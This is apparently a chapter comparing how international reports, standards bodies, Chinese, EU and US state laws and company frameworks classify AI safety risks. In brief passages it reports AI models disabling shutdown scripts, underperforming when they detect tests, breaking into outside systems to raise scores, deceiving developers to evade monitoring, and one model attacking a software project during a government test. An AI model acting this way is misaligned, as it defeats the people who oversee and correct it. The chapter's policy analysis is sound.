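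Under the engineering conception, however, the rise on test A may be a real gain in safety. Software that misses fewer urgent scans will harm fewer patients, even if it improved because it is more capable in general. For someone who fears catastrophe, the same rise may be bad news, since a more capable model is also more dangerous if it pursues the wrong goal. Whether the company's advertisement is safetywashing therefore depends partly on which meaning of safety its readers have in mind.

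Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that compromise between the two fields could encourage misleading claims about safety. In a single safety score, good results on hate speech can offset bad ones on deception. Reporting a separate result for each kind of harm, alongside the model's general ability, would make it harder to mislead people.

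## How risk reports and standards sort the ground

To report a separate result for each kind of harm, a company first needs a list of the kinds. Governments and standards bodies have written several such lists, and they differ in how they sort the harms as well as in which ones they include. Suppose four things go wrong:

- A criminal clones the voice of a hospital's finance director and tricks a clerk into sending him £200,000.
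- A hiring program rejects qualified women.
- A chatbot helps a terrorist make a deadly virus.
- An advanced AI system escapes human control.

### Four ways to sort a harm

A list sorted by cause groups the fraud with the virus, because both are misuse, and the hiring program with the escaped system, because neither behaves as its makers intended. Such a list usually has a third class for wide social effects, such as falling wages, which can happen even when every system works properly and nobody misuses one.

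Sorting by severity puts the virus and the escaped system together, far above the fraud and the hiring program. Sorting by time puts the fraud and the hiring program first because such things already happen. Sorting by what is harmed may put all four in different classes, since the fraud takes people's money, the hiring program denies them equal treatment, the virus kills them, and the escaped system takes away control over their future.

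Sorting harms by cause suggests who should prevent them, such as the police for a fraud and the developer for a faulty program. The thing harmed often determines which law applies and which regulator enforces it. Sorting by severity and time helps a government decide when to act. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends a quick response to harms that are frequent and spread fast, and long-term monitoring of those that build up slowly. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before release and a way to shut the system down.

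The choice also affects whose work looks central. A report that ranks risks by severity starts with extinction and may never reach the hiring program, while one that starts with present harms puts extinction near the end, among the speculative risks. Sorting by the thing harmed can give equal treatment its own chapter, which ethics researchers are the obvious people to write. If the report sorts by cause, bias becomes one malfunction among many, and people who study attackers get a large section of their own. Even when a report describes every risk fairly, its organization can influence which ones a busy minister reads about.

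### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. It is the second edition of a report that world leaders asked for at the UK's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and they don't recommend particular policies.

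The report's contributors hold very different views of AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor and Atoosa Kasirzadeh were in the writing group. They may not endorse every sentence, but their participation makes the report hard to dismiss as the work of one faction.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks mainly by cause, into three groups.

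**Malicious use** has four parts:

- *AI-generated content and criminal activity* covers scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. Such cases are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common they are.
- *Influence and manipulation* covers attempts to change people's beliefs. In experiments, AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing. Real campaigns exist but were not yet widespread.
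- *Cyberattacks* covers finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- *Biological and chemical risks* covers help with weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice.

**Malfunctions** has two parts. *Reliability challenges* include invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. *Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

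The **systemic risks** category also has two parts. *Labour market impacts* covers lost jobs and lower wages. Early evidence showed no effect on total employment, but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. *Risks to human autonomy* covers ways AI can weaken people's ability to make informed choices. For example, people may trust a system's answers without checking them, and a small share of the tens of millions who use AI companions show signs of growing loneliness.

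Loss of control is therefore one of eight topics, grouped with faulty code and apart from biological weapons. This placement might seem odd both to people who think AI may kill everyone and to people who think the danger is imaginary. Sorting by cause lets them work on the same report because it doesn't require them to rank the risks.

#### What the 2026 edition leaves out

The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, with bias among the malfunctions and privacy among the systemic risks. None of the four is among the eight topics in the 2026 edition, which Bengio and colleagues narrowed to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explain that policymakers most need help where the science is most uncertain, and that other bodies assess AI's broader effects.

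The main such body is a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first findings, published in July, cover seven domains, including one that combines human rights, information and democracy and another that includes child safety. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. His role in both suggests a division of labour more than a judgement that bias doesn't matter.

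The division still affects what people take "AI safety" to mean. A reader who finds companion apps but not discrimination in the best-known report on the subject could reasonably conclude that discrimination isn't part of AI safety. The test of whether a risk is "emerging" is also hard to apply. Employers have used biased hiring programs for years, but an AI agent that interviews candidates and chooses whom to reject is new, and its biases may be new too.

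The 2026 edition still covered misuse. The 2025 edition had already counted misuse as a safety matter and, as Lin and colleagues note, kept "AI security" for resilience to "technical interference", such as a cyberattack or a leak of a model's source code. By those definitions, the voice fraud was a safety matter, while stealing the voice-cloning program would have been a security matter. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope mainly by removing social harms, so malicious use became the largest group, with four of the eight topics.

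Two shorter updates appeared between the editions. The second came out in November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management. Australia's Department of Industry reproduces it in *Second key update* (2025).

The February 2026 edition uses evidence from before December 2025, and parts of it are already dated. Bengio and colleagues wrote that existing systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of losing control. Five months later, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a British government test. The attack does not meet their definition of loss of control, because people could still stop the model, but it makes the risk harder to treat as purely theoretical.

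### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk that results from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the term in reference to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". The report notes the difference in a footnote that is easy to miss, but whether a risk counts as systemic can depend on which definition is used.

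The EU and the International AI Safety Report use "systemic risk" differently. A chatbot's ability to help a terrorist make a virus is a systemic risk in the EU sense, because millions could die, but the report classifies it as malicious use. An AI system escaping human control is also a systemic risk in the EU sense, but the report classifies it as a malfunction. If many firms' use of many ordinary models modestly reduces demand for junior writers, the report counts that as a systemic risk, although no single model has done large-scale harm.

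The EU defines systemic risk by how much harm a model could do, while the report defines it by how the harm arises. The Act also places extra legal duties on developers of models with systemic risk in the EU sense. Such a developer could show that it has dealt with these risks without showing anything about wages.

Other writers use "systemic" differently. The American standards agency contrasts "systemic" risks with "localized" ones. Fearnley and colleagues, the safety engineers who would leave "systemic harms" out of AI safety, count racial bias in access to healthcare as one of those harms. The 2026 International AI Safety Report doesn't cover that bias under any heading.

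### NIST: safety as one property among seven

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), by contrast, is a voluntary guide for organisations in any industry that design, develop, deploy or use AI. A hospital could apply it to software that sorts scans, even though AI takeovers and biological weapons are not among the hospital's concerns.

NIST describes risks as short-term or long-term, likely or unlikely, localized or systemic, and high-impact or low-impact, but it doesn't build its framework on any of these. It starts with the qualities of a trustworthy system:

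- It does the job it is meant for, and does so consistently ("valid and reliable").
- It is "safe".
- It withstands attacks and recovers from failures ("secure and resilient").
- Somebody answers for it, and people can find out about it ("accountable and transparent").
- People can understand how it works and what its outputs mean ("explainable and interpretable").
- It protects privacy.
- It is "fair", which includes keeping harmful bias under control.

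NIST defines "safe" narrowly, using wording from an ISO/IEC vocabulary. An AI system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". This is close to the engineering conception, since it names physical kinds of damage and requires somebody to define the conditions of use.

The framework therefore covers bias and privacy, but not as part of safety. For people in AI ethics, this has an advantage over the International AI Safety Report, because an organisation that follows the whole framework has to consider both. The disadvantage is that an organisation can call its system "safe" without considering either.

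In practice, the properties overlap. The hospital's software misses 5% of urgent scans, or ten of the 200 it reads each year. Suppose 80% of the patients with urgent scans are white and 20% are Black, and the software misses 4% of the white patients' scans and 9% of the Black patients' scans. It then misses about six scans from white patients and four from Black patients each year. A safety engineer who checks only the total finds nothing wrong. The unequal error rate is a fairness problem, and because it endangers Black patients' health, it is also a safety problem by NIST's definition.

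The catastrophic conception of AI safety does not clearly fit under any one of NIST's seven properties. An AI system that deceives its makers to take power would presumably be unsafe, insecure and unaccountable, but NIST does not list loss of control as a separate property. An organisation that buys software can do little about that risk, but a company that trains frontier models will need other guidance on it.

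#### A framework under revision

According to the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST is revising version 1.0, which it released in January 2023. It has since added guidance, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

The revision is partly political. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to eliminate references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction doesn't mention bias by name, so the "fair" property could survive in some form. But the 2023 text also says responsible AI should be "equitable", and its editors have to decide whether the instruction requires removing that word.

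When a government removes a risk from its guidance, companies that follow the guidance no longer have to consider that risk, and employees who raise it can't cite the guidance, even though the removal doesn't make the harm any rarer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that definitions influence who gets heard, and this case is more convincing than their imagined communities.

### China's framework

China's main classification comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, a second version in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. The law professor Wen Yuheng compares them in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The first dealt with flaws in the technology and risks from its use. The second added "derivative" risks, such as effects on employment and ethics. The third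 gives more attention to agents and to AI in robots. It isn't mandatory, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment. They include invented facts, discrimination by algorithms, leaks of personal information and the poisoning of training data.
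- **Application risks** come from how people use AI and what they connect it to. An agent may have more access than it needs, a robot may injure someone, and a criminal may use AI to attack a network.
- **Derivative risks** are effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics. They also include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

TC260's division resembles the International AI Safety Report's division into malfunctions, misuse and social effects, but the boundaries differ. If an attacker hides a malicious instruction in a document, TC260 counts the weakness this exploits as inherent because it lies in the model. Lin and colleagues would call the same attack a security problem because somebody intended it. TC260 sorts risks more by where in the chain they arise than by intent, which helps in deciding who should fix them.

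China's framework clearly treats bias and privacy as part of AI safety, listing them in its first class of risks beside faulty reasoning and stolen model weights. In this respect it is broader than both the 2026 International AI Safety Report and NIST's definition of "safe". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, which makes a broad list easier to draw up, but a committee could have written a narrower one in Chinese or English.

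#### Content and social order

The framework also covers things that many Western supporters of the broad conception would not want it to. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis of the second version for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, notes the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates what people may publish online, guided the drafting of the third version.

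TC260 lists the output of "illegal information" as a possible result of bad training data and of attacks that bypass a model's safeguards. In China, illegal information includes political speech that the state forbids. The same safety mechanism can therefore fail when a prompt gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent or to criticise the Communist Party, and much the same techniques are used to prevent both. This is a problem for anyone who defines AI safety as the reduction of all harm and lets governments decide what counts as harm.

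TC260 also lists, among inherent risks, the danger that certain countries will use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Wang observed that American officials can present limits on chip exports as a safety measure, but the same limits are a safety risk in the Chinese framework.

#### Loss of control

Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 version, along with concern about the abuse of open-source models. Loss of control had become more prominent by 2026. One of TC260's five governing principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI "always" under human control. The preface warns that models have begun to improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to foresee and manage it.

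The risk appears in all three classes. A model that breaks rules to finish a task, deceives its testers or refuses a user's instructions has an inherent flaw. An agent that decides on its own to attack a computer network poses an application risk. AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk. A box in the framework describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to raise their scores.

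Spreading loss of control across the classes is useful because it connects the distant catastrophe to faults that an engineer can look for today. It also makes the risk harder to track, since an official who reads only the part on derivative risks would miss the evidence for it.

TC260 combines these classes with a grading system based on where and how widely people use an AI system and how intelligent it is. It calls for timely action against threats to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. So although the framework is organized by the three classes, it also considers how serious a risk is and whom or what it threatens.

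### How far published lists agree

The broadest comparison of such lists is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks collected from existing classifications. For its first version, in August 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues extracted 777 risks from 43 classifications, which they found by searching the research literature and asking experts for further documents. The database has grown since.

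They sorted each risk in two ways. The first concerns its cause, and asks whether a person or an AI system brings the harm about, whether on purpose or by accident, and whether before or after the system's release. The second concerns its subject and has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
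- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The word "safety" appears in only one of the seven domains. That domain includes AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals, as well as systems that don't work well enough. Bias and privacy belong to other categories, as they do in NIST's framework.

The team divided the domains into 23 smaller subjects and counted how many each document covered. The average document covered 34%, or about eight of the 23, and the most complete covered 70%. Two average documents could therefore have few or no subjects in common.

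This is better evidence that the lists are incomplete than that their authors disagree. Someone classifying privacy risks will leave out biological weapons without denying that they are dangerous. The percentage also depends on how finely the MIT team divided the subjects, since a document that covers four of the seven domains might cover only six of the 23 smaller subjects. The number of documents that mention a risk doesn't measure how likely or serious it is. The repository is most useful as a checklist, because anyone about to publish a new list can use it to find what their list lacks.

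### Following one fraud through the lists

The case of the criminal who cloned the finance director's voice is a concrete test of these documents. Such frauds are common enough to matter. According to the World Internet Conference, the FBI has recorded campaigns since April 2025 in which attackers used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and tried to obtain money, account access or sensitive information.

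The International AI Safety Report classifies the fraud as malicious use, under AI-generated content and criminal activity. According to the report, as quoted by ASIS International, many of the necessary tools are cheap or free and "require no technical expertise". The MIT repository lists the fraud under malicious actors and attributes it to a person acting intentionally after the system's release. China's framework treats it as an application risk, a class that includes misuse and malicious use of AI.

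NIST's framework fits the case badly. The voice program may be reliable, secure and well explained, and it did what its user asked. One could call it unsafe because the clerk's employer lost property, but only if the program's makers had included fraud among the conditions they defined. The generative AI profile helps somewhat. An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the profile's 12 risks. The closest is "information integrity", which may be one of the subjects affected by the order to remove references to misinformation. The hospital that lost the money might not use AI at all, in which case the framework isn't addressed to it.

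The World Internet Conference sorts AI risks by impact into five classes: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social and structural effects, and catastrophic risks. It puts voice fraud in the first class and, in the second, a deepfake video that falsely showed the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the 2025 election. The two fakes may have involved similar tools, and software that detects synthetic media could help against both, but the victim of the fraud is a person with a bank account and the victim of the video is an electorate. The conference acknowledges that a single incident often belongs in several classes.

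Apart from NIST, then, the lists largely agree about the fraud. They agree much less about other harms:

| Harm | International AI Safety Report 2026 | NIST | China's Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | Malicious use | Closest to "information integrity" in the generative AI profile | Application risk |
| Biased hiring program | Left out | Fairness, separate from safety | Inherent risk |
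| Leak of personal data | Left out | Privacy, separate from safety | Inherent risk |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | No heading of its own | All three classes |

Three officials who each used one of these documents to judge whether AI had become safer over the past year would treat a sharp rise in biased hiring differently. The official using the Chinese framework would count it against safety. The one using NIST's would record it under fairness, and the one using the International AI Safety Report would have no category for it.

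## What laws and company frameworks count as a safety risk

Expert reports aren't binding, so an official who finds one too narrow can use another, but a company has to follow the laws that apply to it. A law's definition of risk determines which models the company has to test, what it has to report and what a regulator can fine it for. Biased hiring programs are among the uses of AI that EU law regulates most closely, but California's main law on frontier AI doesn't cover them.

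### The EU's two tracks

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk categories. Parliament and the member governments later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

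The first track starts from what people use a system for:

- The Act bans a few uses, such as most systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices.
- It treats other uses as high-risk. An annex lists eight fields, which include employment, education, policing and access to essential services such as loans. Suppliers have to manage the system's risks, check the data behind it and make human oversight possible.
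- AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a lift, can also be high-risk.
- Companies have to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

The EU AI Act lists safety separately from health and fundamental rights among the things it aims to protect. A biased hiring program is high-risk under the Act because it threatens people's right to equal treatment, even if no one would call it unsafe. NIST's voluntary framework also separates safety from fairness.

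The second track covers models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk, which is risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the products built on a model. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer then has to evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

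One product can involve both tracks. If a recruitment firm uses a frontier model to build a program that ranks job applicants, the model's developer has duties about systemic risk and the firm has duties about hiring. The firm has these duties even though it only adapted someone else's product. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a business that uses another company's system for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider.

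### What the EU delayed

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became Regulation 2026/1744. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that it moved the dates for high-risk systems but left their obligations on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged. The timetable now looks like this:

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
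|---|---|---|
| Bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Lawmakers presented the delay as relief for business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, that the amendments mostly gave the EU more time, and that lawmakers should have gone further.

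As a side effect of the delay, the Act will work for 16 months more like a law that puts catastrophe first, although it also covers harms such as discrimination. In December 2026, for example, the EU's AI Office can fine a developer that neglects its model's potential to help with a biological weapon, but nobody can yet enforce the Act's rules on a biased hiring program. Rejected applicants can still use older laws against discrimination, but those laws generally help them after the harm has happened, and only if they suspect it.

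### Four risks that developers can't skip

The Act's definition of systemic risk is too general for an engineer to test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes it more specific. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess four risks every time:

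- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes it easier for someone to attack people with them.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model helps with sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for example on a power grid.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

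Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. The Code's suggestions include discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public mental health, but each company decides whether any of these is systemic for its model. A developer could argue that discrimination isn't specific to advanced capabilities, because hiring programs were biased long before frontier models existed. It can't use that argument to skip assessing the risk from biological weapons, which are also older than AI.

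The Code therefore covers a wide range of risks, but its core is narrow. The case of the lonely man who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot falls outside that core because it involves neither a large population nor an important decision-maker. If millions of people came to depend on chatbots in this way, a developer should consider it as a risk to public mental health, but no rule sets a threshold for the number of people affected.

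### California's definition of catastrophe

California's legislators did choose a number. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces its text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

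- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The harm also has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
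- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

There is no engineering or ethical reason to set the threshold at exactly 50 people. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives it as more than 100, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. The change probably made little difference to companies' plans, because nobody can predict whether a terrorist's virus would injure 60 people or 120.

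SB 53 sets a minimum severity for a catastrophe but no maximum likelihood, so it gives developers no equivalent of the limit of 0.2 expected harms a year in the earlier hospital example. Each large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does if so. The state can penalise the company for breaking its own framework or misleading people about it. An earlier draft of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law only makes companies describe how they use outside assessors.

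Who has to comply also depends on two thresholds. A frontier model took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the EU's figure, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that this covers about five to eight companies. A model trained with slightly less computing power is exempt, however dangerous it is. The legislators foresaw this problem and warned in the law's preamble that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

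### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bill legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban and follows California's closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

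The New York and California laws differ mainly in enforcement. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says developers will have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" in New York, compared with 15 days in California. In New York, failing to report or giving inaccurate information can cost a developer $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will oversee the law and can write further rules, a general power that California did not give its own agency.

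### Fifty victims and fifty-one

Suppose a frontier model gives a terrorist expert help with a chemical weapon, using information that he couldn't have found elsewhere, and his attack kills or seriously injures 50 people. On the most natural reading of SB 53, the developer doesn't have to report the attack as a critical safety incident, because the harm isn't catastrophic and nobody stole the model or lost control of it. If the attack killed or seriously injured 51 people, the developer would have to report it within 15 days.

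The wording allows a lawyer to argue that the risk was catastrophic before the attack, since the gas might easily have hurt hundreds, and that the developer should therefore report the attack even if it had only 50 victims. The developer's earlier duties are the same either way, because it has to assess whether its model could help with chemical weapons before anyone knows how many people an attack would hurt.

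Other incidents are reportable with far fewer victims. California's and New York's definitions of a critical safety incident include a theft of model weights that leads to an injury, and a loss of control that leads to one. They also include a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. That last kind needs no victim at all. Four invented cases show how unevenly the rules treat the number of people hurt:

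| Case | Killed or seriously injured | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Gas attack with a frontier model's help | 50 | Probably not |
| The same attack | 51 | Yes |
| A frontier model escapes control and disables a hospital's equipment | 1 | Yes |
| A frontier model gives wrong drug doses in 100 separate conversations | 100 | No |

Under the EU's AI Act, a single death can make an incident "serious" if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. The EU has no similar threshold at 51 deaths.

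The $1 billion threshold raises a different problem, because SB 53 doesn't define a "single incident". Suppose a model acting without supervision tricks 5,001 companies into paying it $200,000 each. The total is just over $1 billion, and theft by false pretences is on California's list of causes. The campaign is a catastrophe if a court treats it as one incident, but not if the court counts 5,001 separate incidents, because each loss is far below the threshold.

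### What the companies track

The large developers had frameworks of this kind before any state required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 of these frameworks and finds that they share several parts. One is a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new precautions. Others are protection of the model's weights and limits on what users can do with it.

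A capability threshold comes earlier in the chain of events than California's threshold of 50 victims. A company can test whether a model gives a novice significant help with a virus, but not how many people the virus would kill. SB 53 connects the two by requiring companies to define capability thresholds for catastrophic harm, but it lets them choose the level.

The companies don't all choose the same risks:

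| Risk | Anthropic (version 2.2, 2025) | OpenAI (*Frontier Governance Framework*) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Under study, no threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Loss of control | Partly, through thresholds for AI that automates AI research | Threshold | Partly, through thresholds for automated research and early work on deception |
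| Biased decisions, loss of privacy, everyday fraud | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its column shows the company's original rules. The changes began with a third version in February 2026, which added regular public reports on risk. Google DeepMind has also updated its document. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for "severe risks" and complements the company's other responsibility and safety practices.

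Those other practices cover most of the last row. Usage policies forbid customers to commit fraud or harass people, and product teams train models to refuse slurs and respond carefully to users in distress. This work may prevent more harm in a given year than the thresholds do. But unlike a threshold, which binds the developer, a usage policy puts the duty on the customer. In the ISO/IEC order of priority, telling users what not to do comes last.

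The division between the two also shifts over time. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked in its Preparedness Framework, and said it would handle it through usage policies and rules for its models' behaviour. The company later included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for the Code of Practice's four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It probably did so because European rules require signatories to assess that risk. The document also has a part on "critical safety incidents", which is California's term.

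Law can therefore change what a company treats as a safety risk, but a company can also write a framework mainly to satisfy the law. METR based its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), chiefly on the Code, and added material from SB 53 in November 2025. METR warned that it did not believe the new version was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A developer that copied the template could go a long way towards complying with both laws and still, in METR's judgement, not be safe enough.

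### Harm spread thinly

Numerical thresholds have several advantages. A company can tell before it trains a model whether the law will apply, and an outsider may be able to check this. SB 53 instructs officials to consider both points when they revise its definitions. Thresholds also spare small firms from paperwork meant for a few very large ones, and they focus the law on the disasters that the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent.

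The objection is that they miss harm spread thinly over many people. Suppose a frontier chatbot has 500 million users, and its medical advice seriously injures one in five million of them each year. That is 100 people a year, about twice as many as in the gas attack. But the injuries happen in 100 different homes, so they are not a single incident, and bad medical advice isn't one of California's three causes. A hiring program that wrongly rejects 10,000 women doesn't count either, because nobody dies and no property is lost.

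Lowering the threshold from 50 victims to one wouldn't cover these cases, because they would still lack a listed cause. Removing the list and the words "single incident" would cover them, but they would be hard to detect. Suppose one user in 5,000 suffers a serious injury from medicines each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 500 million users, that makes about 100,000 injuries. Chance alone would typically change that total by about 300 from one year to the next, so an extra 100 injuries caused by AI wouldn't be noticeable.

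Some harms, such as the discrimination by normally working systems that Wang describes, involve no incident to count, so a regulator that waits for incidents will miss them.

Lawmakers can address such harms by regulating how AI is used, regardless of how many people are harmed. The EU's high-risk rules do this, and California has passed several such laws separately from SB 53.

#### Companion chatbots

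On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI, whose chatbot Raine had used, supported the law.

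SB 1119 strengthens SB 243, an earlier law on companion chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 1119 as the only American law that requires operators of these chatbots both to document a comprehensive assessment of the risks to children and to undergo independent child safety audits. The audit rules for companion chatbots are stricter than those for frontier models, since SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit even of a model that might help with a biological weapon.

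#### Automated decisions

SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", stops employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on it, a human has to corroborate its output. They also have to notify the worker and, if asked, describe the data they used. Tobey and colleagues say that no other state has such a ban. Another bill, SB 503, requires developers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in software that helps doctors make decisions.

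The advantage of these laws over a threshold is that they apply even when only one worker or patient is affected. But a company can comply with them without achieving much. A manager who has to corroborate 200 dismissals in a morning may approve them all, just as the tired doctor in the hospital treats "routine" as a diagnosis. The laws also cover only the uses that legislators thought of. SB 947 covers dismissals and discipline, so another law would have to cover a biased hiring program.

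*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor Newsom, 2026) uses "AI safety" broadly, announcing laws on dismissals, clinical bias, deepfakes and the sale of genetic material as additions to the state's "AI safety framework". SB 53, the California law that regulates frontier developers, uses "safety" much more narrowly. Its definition of a critical safety incident is close to the catastrophic conception of AI safety.

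The objection about thin harm shows that a threshold of 50 victims can't define AI safety. It isn't a reason for SB 53 to drop the threshold, because a law against catastrophes doesn't also have to cover lesser harms. California can cover those with other laws. The objection would matter far more if a single federal law replaced them all.

### Who gets to write the definition

President Trump has sought federal pre-emption for AI, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. According to the firm DWT, his order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and New York's and California's frontier laws may be prime targets. A later White House policy framework called for pre-empting state laws that regulate AI development. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. Overriding one takes an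 act of Congress or a court ruling, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law overriding state rules on AI.

It came under pressure from both sides during the autumn:

- In September, senators negotiated a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
- Two days after that report, a coalition of organisations asked the Senate for binding federal standards that would leave states free to go further. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, has signatories as different as Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute.
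- In October, Senator Maria Cantwell outlined a framework for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replied for the libertarian Cato Institute that a federal law would help only if it pre-empted the states, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

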